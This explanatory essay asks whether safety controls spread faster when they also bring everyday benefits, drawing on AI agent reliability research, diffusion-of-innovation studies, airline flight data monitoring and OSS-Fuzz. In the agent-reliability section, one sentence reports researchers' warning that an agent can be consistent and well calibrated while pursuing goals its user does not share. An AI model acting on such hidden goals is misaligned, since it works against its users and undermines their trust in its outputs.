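# Do AI safety controls spread faster when they also catch ordinary bugs?

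## Why useful safety measures go unadopted, and what a co-benefit changes

A safety control is a tool, rule or barrier meant to prevent or limit serious harm, such as a seat belt, a fire door or software that keeps intruders out of a network. Many controls spread slowly even when engineers agree that they work, because the owner pays for them every year and the disaster may never happen. Some controls are also useful day to day because they catch common faults, cut rework or remove interruptions. If these everyday benefits speed adoption, people who worry about severe harm from AI could achieve more by building controls that companies want for other reasons than by arguing about rare disasters.

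### An everyday example

Suppose the owner of an online shop fears that an intruder or a careless employee could steal or destroy the records of customers' addresses and orders in its database. She allows only two members of staff to delete anything, and she installs a program that logs every change, with the time and the account responsible. Both precautions are safety controls. The log is also safety instrumentation, which means controls that record, test or check what a system does.

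Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under the conditions it meets. For the shop, that means taking orders correctly on quiet days, in the week before Christmas, and when the payment company's servers are slow. The log helps with reliability too, because when an order vanishes, a programmer can look up what happened in minutes instead of guessing for an afternoon. The time saved is a co-benefit, meaning a gain from a safety control that its owner would value even if there were no threat of serious harm. The deletion rule has a smaller co-benefit, because it prevents occasional mistakes but also makes staff wait for a colleague.

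If thieves copy the records, customers suffer much of the harm. Economists call this an external cost because it falls on people other than the one who decides whether to adopt the control.

### The four parts of agent reliability

Reliability is harder to define for an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a database to carry out a task. Engineers traditionally define it as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argued that this definition does not carry over directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University paper that first appeared in February 2026. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance the web pages and instructions it will meet. They proposed four measurable properties, drawn from practice in aviation,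 nuclear power and similar industries.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. To score the consistency of outcomes, the researchers ran each task five times and averaged (2*s* − 1)² over all tasks, where *s* is the task's success rate. A task with five successes scores 1, and a task with three scores 0.04. A task with five failures also scores 1, so an agent that fails every run gets a perfect score.

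Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a database returns its fields in a different order, or a user rephrases the request. The measure is accuracy under the altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so a user knows when to check the work.

The paper defines safety narrowly, in terms of how much damage failures do. To score it, the researchers multiply the probability that the agent breaks a constraint by the average severity when it does, then subtract the result from 1. They left this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

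The researchers wrote that all four properties are "independent of raw capability", so a weaker agent can be dependable within its range while a very capable one is unreliable. This is a claim about what the measures mean, and capability and reliability can still rise together. In tests of 15 models, calibration (the match between confidence and success), robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new releases. The researchers accept that the distinction disappears at perfect accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent.

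Newer models still show a gap between succeeding at a task once and succeeding every time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November test of coding agents, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, against 36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, against 9 for Opus. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the user can make several attempts.

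The claim that reliability is independent of capability is strongest for consistency and weaker for robustness. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that the five strongest agents went from solving 92.9% of tasks to 46.3% when hazards were added. For every model given four attempts at each task, more of the drop came from tasks it could no longer solve at all, which the study classes as lost capability, than from tasks it solved only sometimes. On the Princeton measure, a fall in accuracy under altered conditions counts as poor robustness, and therefore as poor reliability.

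A company that pays for reliability may therefore get little protection against severe harm. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks or whether a model's values are aligned, and they warned that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

### Preventive innovations

Everett Rogers, a communication scholar, used the term "preventive innovation" for a new idea that someone adopts now to avoid an unwanted event that might happen later. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) gave seat belts, insurance, contraceptives and earthquake preparations as examples. The benefit comes late, at an unknown time, and is uncertain because the event might not have happened anyway. When the measure works, there is usually nothing to see. Rogers concluded that people have weak motives to adopt such ideas and often do so slowly.

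His reasoning rests on the broader finding that relative advantage, the degree to which people see a new idea as better than what it replaces, is one of the best predictors of how fast the idea spreads. An immediate reward is part of that advantage. In the fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) noted that mobile phones took only a few years to reach wide use in the United States, while seat belts took decades. He also cited surveys in countries such as India and Pakistan in which at least 80% of parents knew about family planning and favoured it, but only 15% or 20% had adopted a method.

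These comparisons do not isolate delay as the cause. Rogers attributed the family-planning gap to poor access and unwanted side effects, and most of the studies of relative advantage covered American commercial farmers, who were weighing profits. Even quick, visible benefits do not always lead to adoption, as the history of scurvy shows. In 1601 an English captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died by halfway through the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus fruit until 1795, though it readily accepted new ships and guns. Rogers attributed the slow adoption to rival remedies, each with its supporters, and to the low standing of James Lind, the naval physician who confirmed the effect in 1747.

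There is also evidence against the idea that prevention puts people off. In *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023) analysed 284 responses to a survey on a Finnish electricity company's website about renting solar panels or buying solar power. The preventive quality of solar power, mainly its help against climate change, raised people's intention to adopt it more than any other factor measured, although the researchers had expected it to lower that intention. But the respondents had chosen to take part, and the survey recorded only intentions. The family-planning figures show how large the gap between intention and action can be.

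A co-benefit supplies the early, visible reward that prevention lacks. Rogers describes a nearly pure example. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, a two-year health campaign persuaded only eleven of 200 families to boil their drinking water. One villager, Mrs. A, boiled hers every morning because she had a sinus infection. Local custom held that sick people must avoid "cold" things, and that boiling removed this quality from water. She knew nothing about germs, but boiling the water still protected her from them. The custom also barred healthy people from drinking boiled water, so she would have had a reason to stop once she recovered.

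### The adoption rule

The firm's choice comes down to a short sum. Let *r* be the yearly co-benefit in dollars, *p* the yearly chance of disaster that the control removes, *L* the firm's own loss in a disaster and *c* the control's yearly cost. The firm adopts when

*r* + *p* × *L* > *c*

Society also counts *E*, the loss that falls on everyone else, so the control is worth having when

*r* + *p* × (*L* + *E*) > *c*

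A hypothetical control costs $100,000 a year and removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the firm $20 million and other people $500 million.

| Per year | No co-benefit | Co-benefit of $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-benefit, *r* | $0 | $90,000 |
| Firm's expected loss avoided, *p* × *L* | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost, *c* | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Firm's net result | −$80,000 | +$10,000 |
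| Others' expected loss avoided, *p* × *E* | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Society's net result | +$420,000 | +$510,000 |

The firm adopts the measure only with the co-benefit, because without it the measure would cost the firm more than it saves. Adoption would benefit society either way. The co-benefit only has to cover the $80,000 of the cost that the firm's own safety gain does not, so a co-benefit of $70,000 would not change the firm's decision. Nor would a larger firm with $150 million to lose need a co-benefit of $90,000, because its expected saving of $150,000 already exceeds the cost.

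The rule assumes that the firm knows *p* and weighs a rare loss at its expected value. Managers can seldom estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance from experience, but they can see hours saved on debugging within weeks. Even a manager who doubts the safety case altogether can count *r*. *L* is also limited, because a company worth $20 million cannot lose much more than that, however large *E* becomes.

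The gap between the two sums is familiar. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that external costs may make it rational for firms to spend too little on cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem for AI, where incentives weaken further if harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Fines and legal liability move part of *E* into *L*. Formal models such as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also include competition between firms.

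Even a large external loss justifies only a limited increase in spending. In the model from *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), external losses raise the socially best level of security spending by at most 37% of their expected value. If the $500,000 in the example were the whole expected external loss, the increase would be at most $185,000 a year.

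### Adopting a control and setting its strictness

A firm that has adopted a control still has to decide how often to run it, what it covers, who may override it and how readily it raises an alarm. The firm takes each step towards a stricter setting if the extra co-benefit plus the extra reduction in its own expected loss exceeds the extra cost.

Suppose the firm in the example could extend the control for another $60,000 a year. The extension would remove a further 0.05% of yearly risk but catch no more everyday faults. The firm would decline, because it would save only $10,000 in expected losses, although society as a whole would save $260,000. The original $90,000 would not affect the decision, because the firm keeps it either way. If the stricter setting also interrupted daily work, it would reduce the co-benefit, and the firm would have a reason to loosen the control instead. A co-benefit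 can therefore lead a firm to adopt a control but leave it at the setting that suits ordinary work.

Rogers reviewed payments for family planning and concluded that incentives increase the number of adopters but may lower the quality of their decisions, since people who adopt partly for the reward have less reason to continue. The parallel with co-benefits is imperfect because a co-benefit, unlike a payment, lasts as long as the control stays useful.

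Rogers also described "re-invention", the changes that users make to an innovation when they use it. In a national survey of American schools that had adopted new teaching programmes, 56% used only selected parts. Rogers did not regard this as a fault, because schools were more likely to keep programmes they had adapted. With a safety control, it matters which parts adopters drop. A busy team is most likely to cut the part that never helps on an ordinary day, and a simple count of adopters will not show that the part is gone.

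### How to tell whether a co-benefit caused adoption

A list of popular controls that also catch bugs proves little, because it omits the controls that caught bugs but didn't spread. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from it. Rogers criticised his own field for a similar bias, saying that researchers had paid little attention to rejection, and especially to people who never seriously considered an innovation. A firm that adopted one of the listed controls may also have had so much to lose that it would have done so without any co-benefit.

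Adopters' own explanations also tend to overstate the co-benefit. A team can count the bugs a tool has found but not the disasters that did not happen, so it may credit the everyday savings even if it bought the tool out of fear of a disaster. Other causes of adoption often occur at the same time. A widely reported accident raises managers' estimate of *p*, a supplier that switches the control on by default lowers *c*, and a new fine raises *L*.

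An experiment would separate these causes. Rogers reported an experiment among Iowa farmers in which a free trial of a new weed spray shortened their decision time by about a year. A software company could offer the same control to similar teams, at the same price and with the same protection, but let only some of them see the ordinary bugs it finds. If those teams adopted it more often, the co-benefit would be the likely reason. Comparing the teams' settings a year later would show whether seeing the bugs also affected how strictly they set the control.

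Without an experiment, the next best evidence is when a control is adopted and how its uptake compares with that of other controls. Adoption that rises after a control begins to save work, and before any accident or mandate, favours the co-benefit explanation. So does higher uptake of a control that saves work than of one that doesn't, if their costs and protection are similar. A control that spreads without a co-benefit shows that other forces can be enough, though a co-benefit might still have helped. The most telling evidence may be what users do when a control stops saving work but the danger remains. If they switch it off, they were keeping it on because it saved work.

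## Flight data monitoring in airlines

Airliners carry flight data recorders, the "black boxes" that help investigators reconstruct a crash. Some airlines also study recordings of routine flights. They look for habits and conditions that could cause an accident, such as descending too fast before landing, and try to correct them. Americans call this practice Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), and other countries usually call it flight data monitoring. The recordings can also help an airline save fuel and avoid unnecessary engine repairs.

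### From the recorder to the corrective action

Crash recorders are poorly suited to flight data monitoring because they typically keep only the last 25 hours of data, and frequent copying wore out the older models. Airlines therefore added a second device, the quick access recorder, which in the 1990s stored 100 to 200 hours of flight data on a removable disk or card. *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the US General Accounting Office, described how airlines used it. The device recorded measurements such as altitude, ground speed and throttle setting, some many times a second. Every 3 to 20 days, staff removed the disk and sent it to a central office.

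The airlines' software checked each flight for 40 to 80 predefined events. Each event had a threshold that depended on aircraft type, phase of flight and often altitude. At Continental Airlines, for example, the software flagged a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute when the aircraft was less than 500 feet above the ground. Al Baldwin, who managed the airline's programme, gave this example in *Aviation Safety* (1998), the Flight Safety Foundation's updated edition of the GAO report.

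A monitoring team then checks whether each flagged event was a real problem. Its members are airline pilots who do this work part-time, and most are usually union representatives. In one case the software correctly detected heavy rudder use on landing, but the team deleted the event because the pilot had been dealing with a crosswind. If the team needs to ask the crew what happened, it goes through a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' union, who can link the data to a particular flight. Under *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, nobody may follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. The team can recommend more training, a new procedure or a change to equipment. The airline then watches the trend to see whether the change worked.

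One airline found that its pilots exceeded the limit for descent rate far more often at one runway than at others. The cause was an air traffic control procedure that brought aircraft in too high, so pilots had to descend steeply. The airline took its findings to the FAA, which changed the approach. Managers often knew about steep approaches from pilots' reports, but the recordings let them show how common the problem was.

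Continental used its data to list the ten airports where its aircraft made the most unstable approaches. It put warnings on pilots' charts and covered unstable approaches in refresher training, and within a year the worst airport had dropped off the list. Continental had no comparison group, so other changes at that airport may have contributed.

### What the programme saves

Before FOQA, an airline generally relied on the pilot's judgement to decide whether an overheated engine needed attention. FOQA recordings show how hot the engine became and for how long, so managers can avoid an unnecessary overhaul. The recordings can also reveal that an aircraft is burning too much fuel because misadjusted control surfaces are causing drag.

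An FAA contractor estimated the value of these gains, and GAO published the estimates for three sizes of programme. The last row of the table leaves out savings from avoided accidents.

| Per year | 15 aircraft | 50 aircraft | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $483,500 | $759,000 | $1,267,000 |
| Fuel savings | $145,800 | $486,000 | $972,000 |
| Engine maintenance savings | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
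| Savings from fewer accidents | $49,500 | $165,000 | $330,000 |
| Net result | +$11,800 | +$892,000 | +$2,035,000 |
| Net result without accident savings | −$37,700 | +$727,000 | +$1,705,000 |

For an airline with 50 aircraft, fuel and engine maintenance make up 90% of the savings. Accident savings alone would cover about a fifth of the cost, leaving a loss of $594,000 a year. By the adoption rule in the previous section, the fuel and maintenance savings therefore determine whether the airline adopts the programme. With 15 aircraft, the programme barely breaks even because a small airline still needs analysts and a manager, and its staff cost $385,000 a year, compared with $500,000 for 50 aircraft.

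These figures are weak evidence of what airlines saved. They were preliminary, and GAO could not verify them. The contractor assumed a 0.5% cut in fuel use and a 1% cut in engine maintenance costs after talking to one airline in the FAA's trial. The accident savings assume a hypothetical 1% cut in accident costs, at $150 million for each aircraft lost. This assumption largely determines the 90% figure. If $165,000 is 1% of the yearly accident cost for 50 aircraft, a 5% cut would save $825,000, and the programme would pay for itself through accident savings alone.

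NAVAIR, the US Navy's aircraft development command, later made a much larger claim while promoting a similar programme. It wrote that US Airways had reduced engine over-temperatures by 87% in the five years since it adopted FOQA and saved more than $100 million in maintenance. If those savings built up over the five years, they would average $20 million a year. A fleet would need 1,000 aircraft to save that much under the contractor's estimate, and US Airways had 346 in 2011.

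The first American airlines to adopt flight data monitoring may have expected savings, but they started before most of the savings arrived. Baldwin expected the clearest economic benefits to come from operations and maintenance, and said, "That's how FOQA will succeed." He explained that the money saved by avoiding accidents is hard to estimate. But in 1998 his own analysts were spending their time on safety, and large savings were still a prospect. Other airlines were planning to use the data to cut maintenance costs.

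The maintenance and efficiency benefits may have done more to increase the share of aircraft with recorders. An airline can find general safety trends with recorders on part of its fleet, but it needs them on most or all of its aircraft to find the one with a failing engine or excessive drag. GAO expected airlines to equip more aircraft as they added maintenance and efficiency to their programmes. Cost also limited coverage, because airlines generally did not plan to equip older aircraft that were expensive to convert and close to retirement.

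### Fear of how the data would be used

In 1997 about 33 foreign airlines had flight data monitoring programmes, but in the United States only United, US Airways, Continental and Alaska did. These counts exaggerate the gap, because they compare one country with the rest of the world and the four American airlines were among the ten largest US passenger airlines. The programmes' start dates are better evidence of the gap. British Airways began analysing routine flights in 1962, and at least eight foreign airlines had more than 25 years' experience, while the oldest of the four American programmes dated from 1995.

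American airlines could save fuel in the same way as foreign ones, so a lack of side benefits does not explain the delay. Airline officials and pilots' representatives agreed that the main obstacle was uncertainty about who could use the data and for what purpose.

Pilots feared that the FAA or their own managers would use FOQA data to punish them. In February 1995 the head of the FAA promised in a letter not to use the data in enforcement, but pilots and airlines wanted a binding rule. The agency's lawyers objected that it could not legally promise to ignore evidence that an aircraft was unsafe or a pilot unqualified. Airlines also worried about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets reporters and the public request records that federal agencies hold, so they kept the data on their own premises and showed the FAA only overall trends.

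Lawsuits were the hardest problem. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so plaintiffs can seek an airline's records of its own mistakes. After a USAir crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, a court ordered the airline to hand over internal safety documents, though it barred the plaintiffs from using them outside the case. The court reasoned that airlines would keep auditing themselves because they had a keen interest in safety. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, another court protected reports that pilots had filed voluntarily, because disclosure might discourage them from reporting. That protection was not absolute, and other courts did not have to follow the ruling. GAO found no case in which anyone had demanded FOQA data, but airlines could not rule it out. A company that uses tracing to record what its AI agents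 do also creates records that a court might order it to hand over.

Terry Clark, director of flight safety at Alaska Airlines, warned that no airline would keep a single quick access recorder if the FAA got its rule wrong. Taken literally, his warning means airlines would have given up the fuel and engine savings to avoid the legal risk. The pilots' union was less worried for its own members, but saw civil lawsuits as the greatest threat to the programmes.

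The fear also affected how airlines set up their programmes. Agreements with pilots' unions usually required the airline to remove the crew's identity within seven days, and three of the four airlines destroyed the detailed data within 30 days. This made it safer for pilots to take part, but an analyst who noticed a rare problem months later would have only the trend figures.

### Legal protection and mandates

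The FAA took more than six years to turn its 1995 promise into a regulation. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme against an airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. Earlier that year, FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) had implemented a 1996 law that protects certain voluntary safety reports from public disclosure. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information as Protected* (2003) extended this protection to flight data. These rules restrict what the FAA may do with the data, but they do not stop a court from ordering an airline to produce its own records.

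Other countries moved towards a mandate. The journalist David Learmount reported that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, planned to require flight data analysis before any member state did. Its standard took effect on 1 January 2005. According to *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the standard applies to operators of aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg, well below the weight of a Boeing 737. The programme must be non-punitive and protect the sources of its data, which provides some of the protection American pilots had wanted. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025) describes an extension to aeroplanes above 15,000 kg with more than 19 passenger seats, if their first certificate of airworthiness is issued in 2027 or later.

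The United States kept its programme voluntary. FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011), a report to Congress, found that 33 of 94 airlines (35%) participated. The others' reasons for not joining included small size or limited resources (17 answers), cost (14), and aircraft that were too old or lacked the equipment (14). Only four answers mentioned disagreements with unions, and none gave data protection as a reason. A few of the airlines that had joined still worried about legal liability.

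By 2026, 57 operators had programmes and four more were awaiting approval, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, the FAA's paperwork for renewing its data collection. This count is not directly comparable with the 2011 count because it covers more types of operator. The agency expected about four new programmes a year. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, wrote in support.

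### How much each cause contributed

The 33 foreign airlines adopted flight data monitoring years before the international standard, so mandates cannot explain how it began. Mandates probably did most to bring in airlines that would never have adopted it by choice. In the United States, about two-thirds of airlines still had no programme in 2011, though some flew only small aircraft that the international rule would not have covered.

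Legal protection is the best explanation for the timing in America. The four early programmes began around the time of the 1995 letter or later, no airline started one in the first eight months of 1998 while the industry waited for a rule, and participation was much wider a decade after the rule. Adoption also became easier because the FAA bought recorders for 15 aircraft at each of three early adopters, as part of a $5.5 million trial, and manufacturers began to deliver some new aircraft with the recorders already installed.

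Savings help explain which airlines joined once legal obstacles had eased. In the 2011 list, 14 of the 16 airlines with at least 100 aircraft had a programme, against three of about 40 with 15 or fewer. This fits the 1997 estimates, in which large fleets gained millions and small ones almost nothing. But large airlines also had newer aircraft, more staff and more to lose in a crash. When participants described the benefits in their own words, only one of 51 answers mentioned money. The most common answer, given nine times, was that the data improved training, checklists and other programmes, which is partly a gain in everyday reliability. Airlines may have played down the savings because the safety regulator was asking about a safety programme.

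Aviation Safety Action Programs, which are cheaper, spread further than flight data monitoring without saving airlines anything on fuel or engines. In these programs, employees report safety problems, including their own mistakes, with some protection from punishment. No recorders are needed. In the same survey, 62 of the 94 airlines ran one, and 16 of the 38 or so smallest airlines had at least one voluntary safety programme of some kind. A low price may have mattered more than a large co-benefit to an airline with ten aircraft.

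## Fuzz testing of open-source software

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs to see which ones make it fail. Security teams use it to find flaws that an attacker could exploit, but most of the failures it uncovers are ordinary bugs. Thousands of open-source developers have fixed bugs found this way. Volunteers maintain much of this software, but Google pays most of the cost of fuzzing it, so the ordinary bugs may not be what persuaded projects to take part.

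### How a fuzzer finds a bug

Most modern fuzzers track coverage, the parts of a program's code that an input causes to run. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes the procedure. A developer supplies a few sample inputs, such as small image files for an image viewer. The fuzzer picks one, changes it slightly and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer reports the input. Otherwise, if the input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it to change again later. The developer must also write a harness, or fuzz target, a short function that passes the fuzzer's data to the part of the program under test.

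A fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss many dangerous bugs, because a program can read or overwrite the wrong memory and keep running. Developers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks. AddressSanitizer, for example, puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory. As soon as the program touches one, AddressSanitizer stops it and reports the error. The checks slow the program down, so developers normally use them only in testing.

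These two lines come from *cb*, an old Unix tool that tidied the layout of programs:

```
while ((cc = getch()) != c)
    string[j++] = cc;
```

The loop reads characters until it reaches a closing character, *c*, and stores each one in an array called *string*. It never checks whether the array is full. Suppose the array has room for 8 characters, the next 8 bytes of memory are unused, and the 8 bytes after those hold the address of the code to run next.

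| Input before the closing character | Without a sanitizer | With AddressSanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 characters | Works normally | Works normally |
| 12 characters | Overwrites unused memory, with no visible effect | Stops at the 9th character |
| 24 random characters | Jumps to a meaningless address and crashes | Stops at the 9th character |
| 24 characters chosen by an attacker | May run code of the attacker's choice | Stops at the 9th character |

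A length check added to stop the crash also blocks the attack. Modern operating systems make the attack harder, and memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind.

### Barton Miller's crash study

Fuzzing began as a way to study reliability. One stormy night in the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line when rain added stray characters to his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed basic Unix programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) turned the accident into an experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which appeared in a leading computing journal in December 1990.

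Researchers wrote a program called *fuzz* that produced random characters, and used it to test 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix. Most utilities received inputs of 1,000 to 100,000 characters, with and without unprintable ones. The researchers counted a utility as failing if it crashed or hung, but did not check whether its output was correct. On the six versions they tested widely, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed, including the popular text editors vi and emacs. Even IBM's version, which had gone through commercial testing, had 12 failures among 49 utilities.

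Some of the faults were also security risks. The file-transfer program *ftp* crashed because it used *gets*, a standard routine that reads text without checking its length. The Internet worm of 1988 had used the same routine to break into computers.

People did not always fix the crashes they found. In an email quoted by McVoy (2022), the Unix pioneer Douglas McIlroy recalled an earlier demonstration in which his colleague Dennis Ritchie fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard Unix directory. Many crashed, but "nobody was moved to fix the offenders". After Miller's study, the researchers gave out their tools and a list of fixes. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the tests in 1995 for *Fuzz Revisited*. Every system they could compare was noticeably more reliable, though failure rates were still significant.

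### Google's OSS-Fuzz

In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. An attacker could ask a server to repeat a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, possibly including its private keys. The server did not crash, so the theft could go unnoticed. The flaw had been in OpenSSL for two years and affected about two million web servers, according to figures cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025).

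Technology companies responded by funding the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support neglected open-source projects. Google worked with the initiative to develop OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs, and launched it in December 2016. Project developers write the harnesses and build instructions. Google's computers then build the software, usually once a day, and fuzz it. When they find a new bug, they send the developers a private report with an input that triggers it, and later check whether a fix has worked. Google normally makes the report public after 90 days, even if the bug hasn't been fixed.

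In *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), Google promised to make software both "secure and stable". Its main example was FreeType, which displays text on more than a billion devices. The fuzzer caught a change that made FreeType read two bytes past the end of a block of memory, and the maintainer fixed the bug the same day.

By May 2017, 47 projects had joined Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The number had grown to 1,320 by August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). According to Google's own page, *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs by May 2025.

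### Which bugs it finds and how fast developers fix them

Security flaws make up between a fifth and a quarter of the bugs that fuzzing finds. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) put the share at 21% of 44,102 reports. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry et al., 2026) found 23.5% among 61,444 bugs. The share varied widely by language, with 46.3% in Java projects but less than 10% in Rust projects.

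Ding and Le Goues sorted 23,907 bugs by their likely effect. About 52% mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory, and 23% were logic errors, such as dividing by zero. Another 14% could leak data from memory, as Heartbleed did, and 2% let an input overwrite memory. Security and reliability bugs overlap, because an attacker can crash a public server on purpose and a logic error can lead to a memory flaw.

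Among the bugs that developers fixed, the median time to a fix was 5.3 days. The times below exclude bugs that the service could not reproduce reliably and bugs that occurred so often they blocked further testing.

| Type of bug | Usual effect | Median days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Program gradually uses up memory | 2.3 |
| Division by zero | Crash or wrong result | 2.8 |
| Write beyond a block of memory | Possible takeover by an attacker | 2.8 |
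| Stack overflow | Crash | 7.5 |
| Timeout | Program hangs or runs very slowly | 10 |

Severity doesn't explain the order in which bugs were fixed well, since developers dealt with some harmless bugs as quickly as the most dangerous ones, perhaps because the harmless ones were easier to fix. Keller and colleagues found an even shorter median of two days, but they measured the time until a developer committed a fix, while Ding and Le Goues measured the time until the fuzzing service confirmed it.

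Developers eventually fixed 88% of the bugs that the service could reproduce reliably, so they evidently thought most were worth some effort, though the threat of publication may also have pushed them to act. They fixed only 14% of the unreliable ones and left 21% of the reproducible timeouts unfixed. Google acknowledged in its progress report *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that not every project regards timeouts and memory exhaustion as bugs. A count of ordinary bugs therefore overstates the co-benefit.

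### Why projects joined

Developers could download good fuzzers for free before 2016, so many more projects could have fuzzed their own code if finding ordinary bugs had been reason enough. The obstacles were skill and computing power. Shirai and colleagues cite a survey in which fuzzing experts reported trouble configuring, compiling and using the tools. They also cite research that recommends at least 24 hours of fuzzing to find bugs efficiently. OSS-Fuzz removed much of this work and provided the computing power for free. In the adoption rule, it mainly lowered *c*, the cost of the control, though its automatic reports also made the bugs easier to act on.

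In May 2017, Google began offering $1,000 for joining OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 for thorough fuzzing. It explained that joining and fixing the bugs was a lot of work for people who might be doing it in their spare time. The top reward rose to $30,000 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*.

Google's cash rewards probably mattered less than the free service. The first 47 projects joined before Google announced them. Google's *Taking the next step* (2023) reports that the programme had paid more than $600,000 to over 65 contributors by February 2023. That is about $9,000 per contributor, but only around $1,000 per project across the 550 or more that had joined by April 2022. Some of the money may also have gone to outsiders who added a project on its maintainers' behalf.

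Google's staff also contacted eligible projects, and the company accepted only those with many users or an important role in the world's computing infrastructure, so the list of members partly reflects Google's priorities. Google had its own reason to pay, because it used open-source software and considered it extremely important to its products and internal work (Google, 2018). If a bug harmed a project's users but not the volunteer who maintained it, Google would bear part of the loss.

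Large companies have fuzzed their own software without a subsidy. Google was fuzzing its Chrome browser before it launched OSS-Fuzz. Microsoft researchers concluded that their fuzzer, SAGE, had saved the company millions of dollars by avoiding security updates to more than a billion computers. These companies had the staff and computers to do it, and a lot to lose from an attack. Evidence from smaller projects is thinner. In a study of 11,341 projects written in Go, which has a built-in fuzzer, fuzz tests made up only 3.15% of all test functions. That suggests limited use even of a built-in fuzzer, but a project may need only a few fuzz tests among hundreds of ordinary ones.

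Developers probably respond to the reports partly because they cover ordinary bugs, but free hosting better explains why so many small projects started fuzzing. Google has not charged for the service, so its records cannot show how many projects would pay for the bug reports alone.

### How thoroughly projects fuzz

After a project joins, the fuzzers test only the code its harness reaches. Shirai and colleagues found that they ran about 30% of newly changed code in the typical Go project and 23% in the typical Python project, but less than 10% in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of 1,311 projects in September 2025, only 563 had at least ten resolved bug reports. Some of the others had only recently joined, but the researchers thought a long period with almost no bugs probably meant a faulty set-up or a harness that tests very little.

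Harnesses also become less useful as the program they test changes. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) found that maintained harnesses covered more code and found more bugs, while neglected ones could become ineffective without anyone noticing. A project can remain on the list of adopters after its fuzzing has largely stopped working. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix bugs that blocked further fuzzing, compared with four for other bugs. They seem to have cared more about immediate bugs than about how much of the program the fuzzer could test.

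Part of Google's reward addressed this problem by offering projects up to $5,000 for harnesses that covered more than 80% of their code, and another $5,000 for making those harnesses part of their regular testing. But good coverage does not guarantee safety. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious vulnerabilities in projects that had used OSS-Fuzz for years.

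### AI bug-finding and the burden on maintainers

A project that starts fuzzing usually finds a backlog of old bugs. Keller and colleagues traced 8,114 bugs to their origin and found that 47% were older than their project's first report from OSS-Fuzz. Bugs found later can also come in bursts, and Ding and Le Goues warned that these bursts could overwhelm developers.

AI has reduced the work of setting up a fuzzer. Google began using AI models to write and improve harnesses in 2023, and the harnesses found new vulnerabilities even in heavily tested programs such as OpenSSL. By 2026 AI systems could also find many flaws by reading the code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, with a specialised fuzzer on Chrome's JavaScript engine from April to September. Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix and the fuzzer found 37. Only 25% of the bugs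 they reported were the same, although further experiments suggested the overlap could be about 60%. Groß recommended using both.

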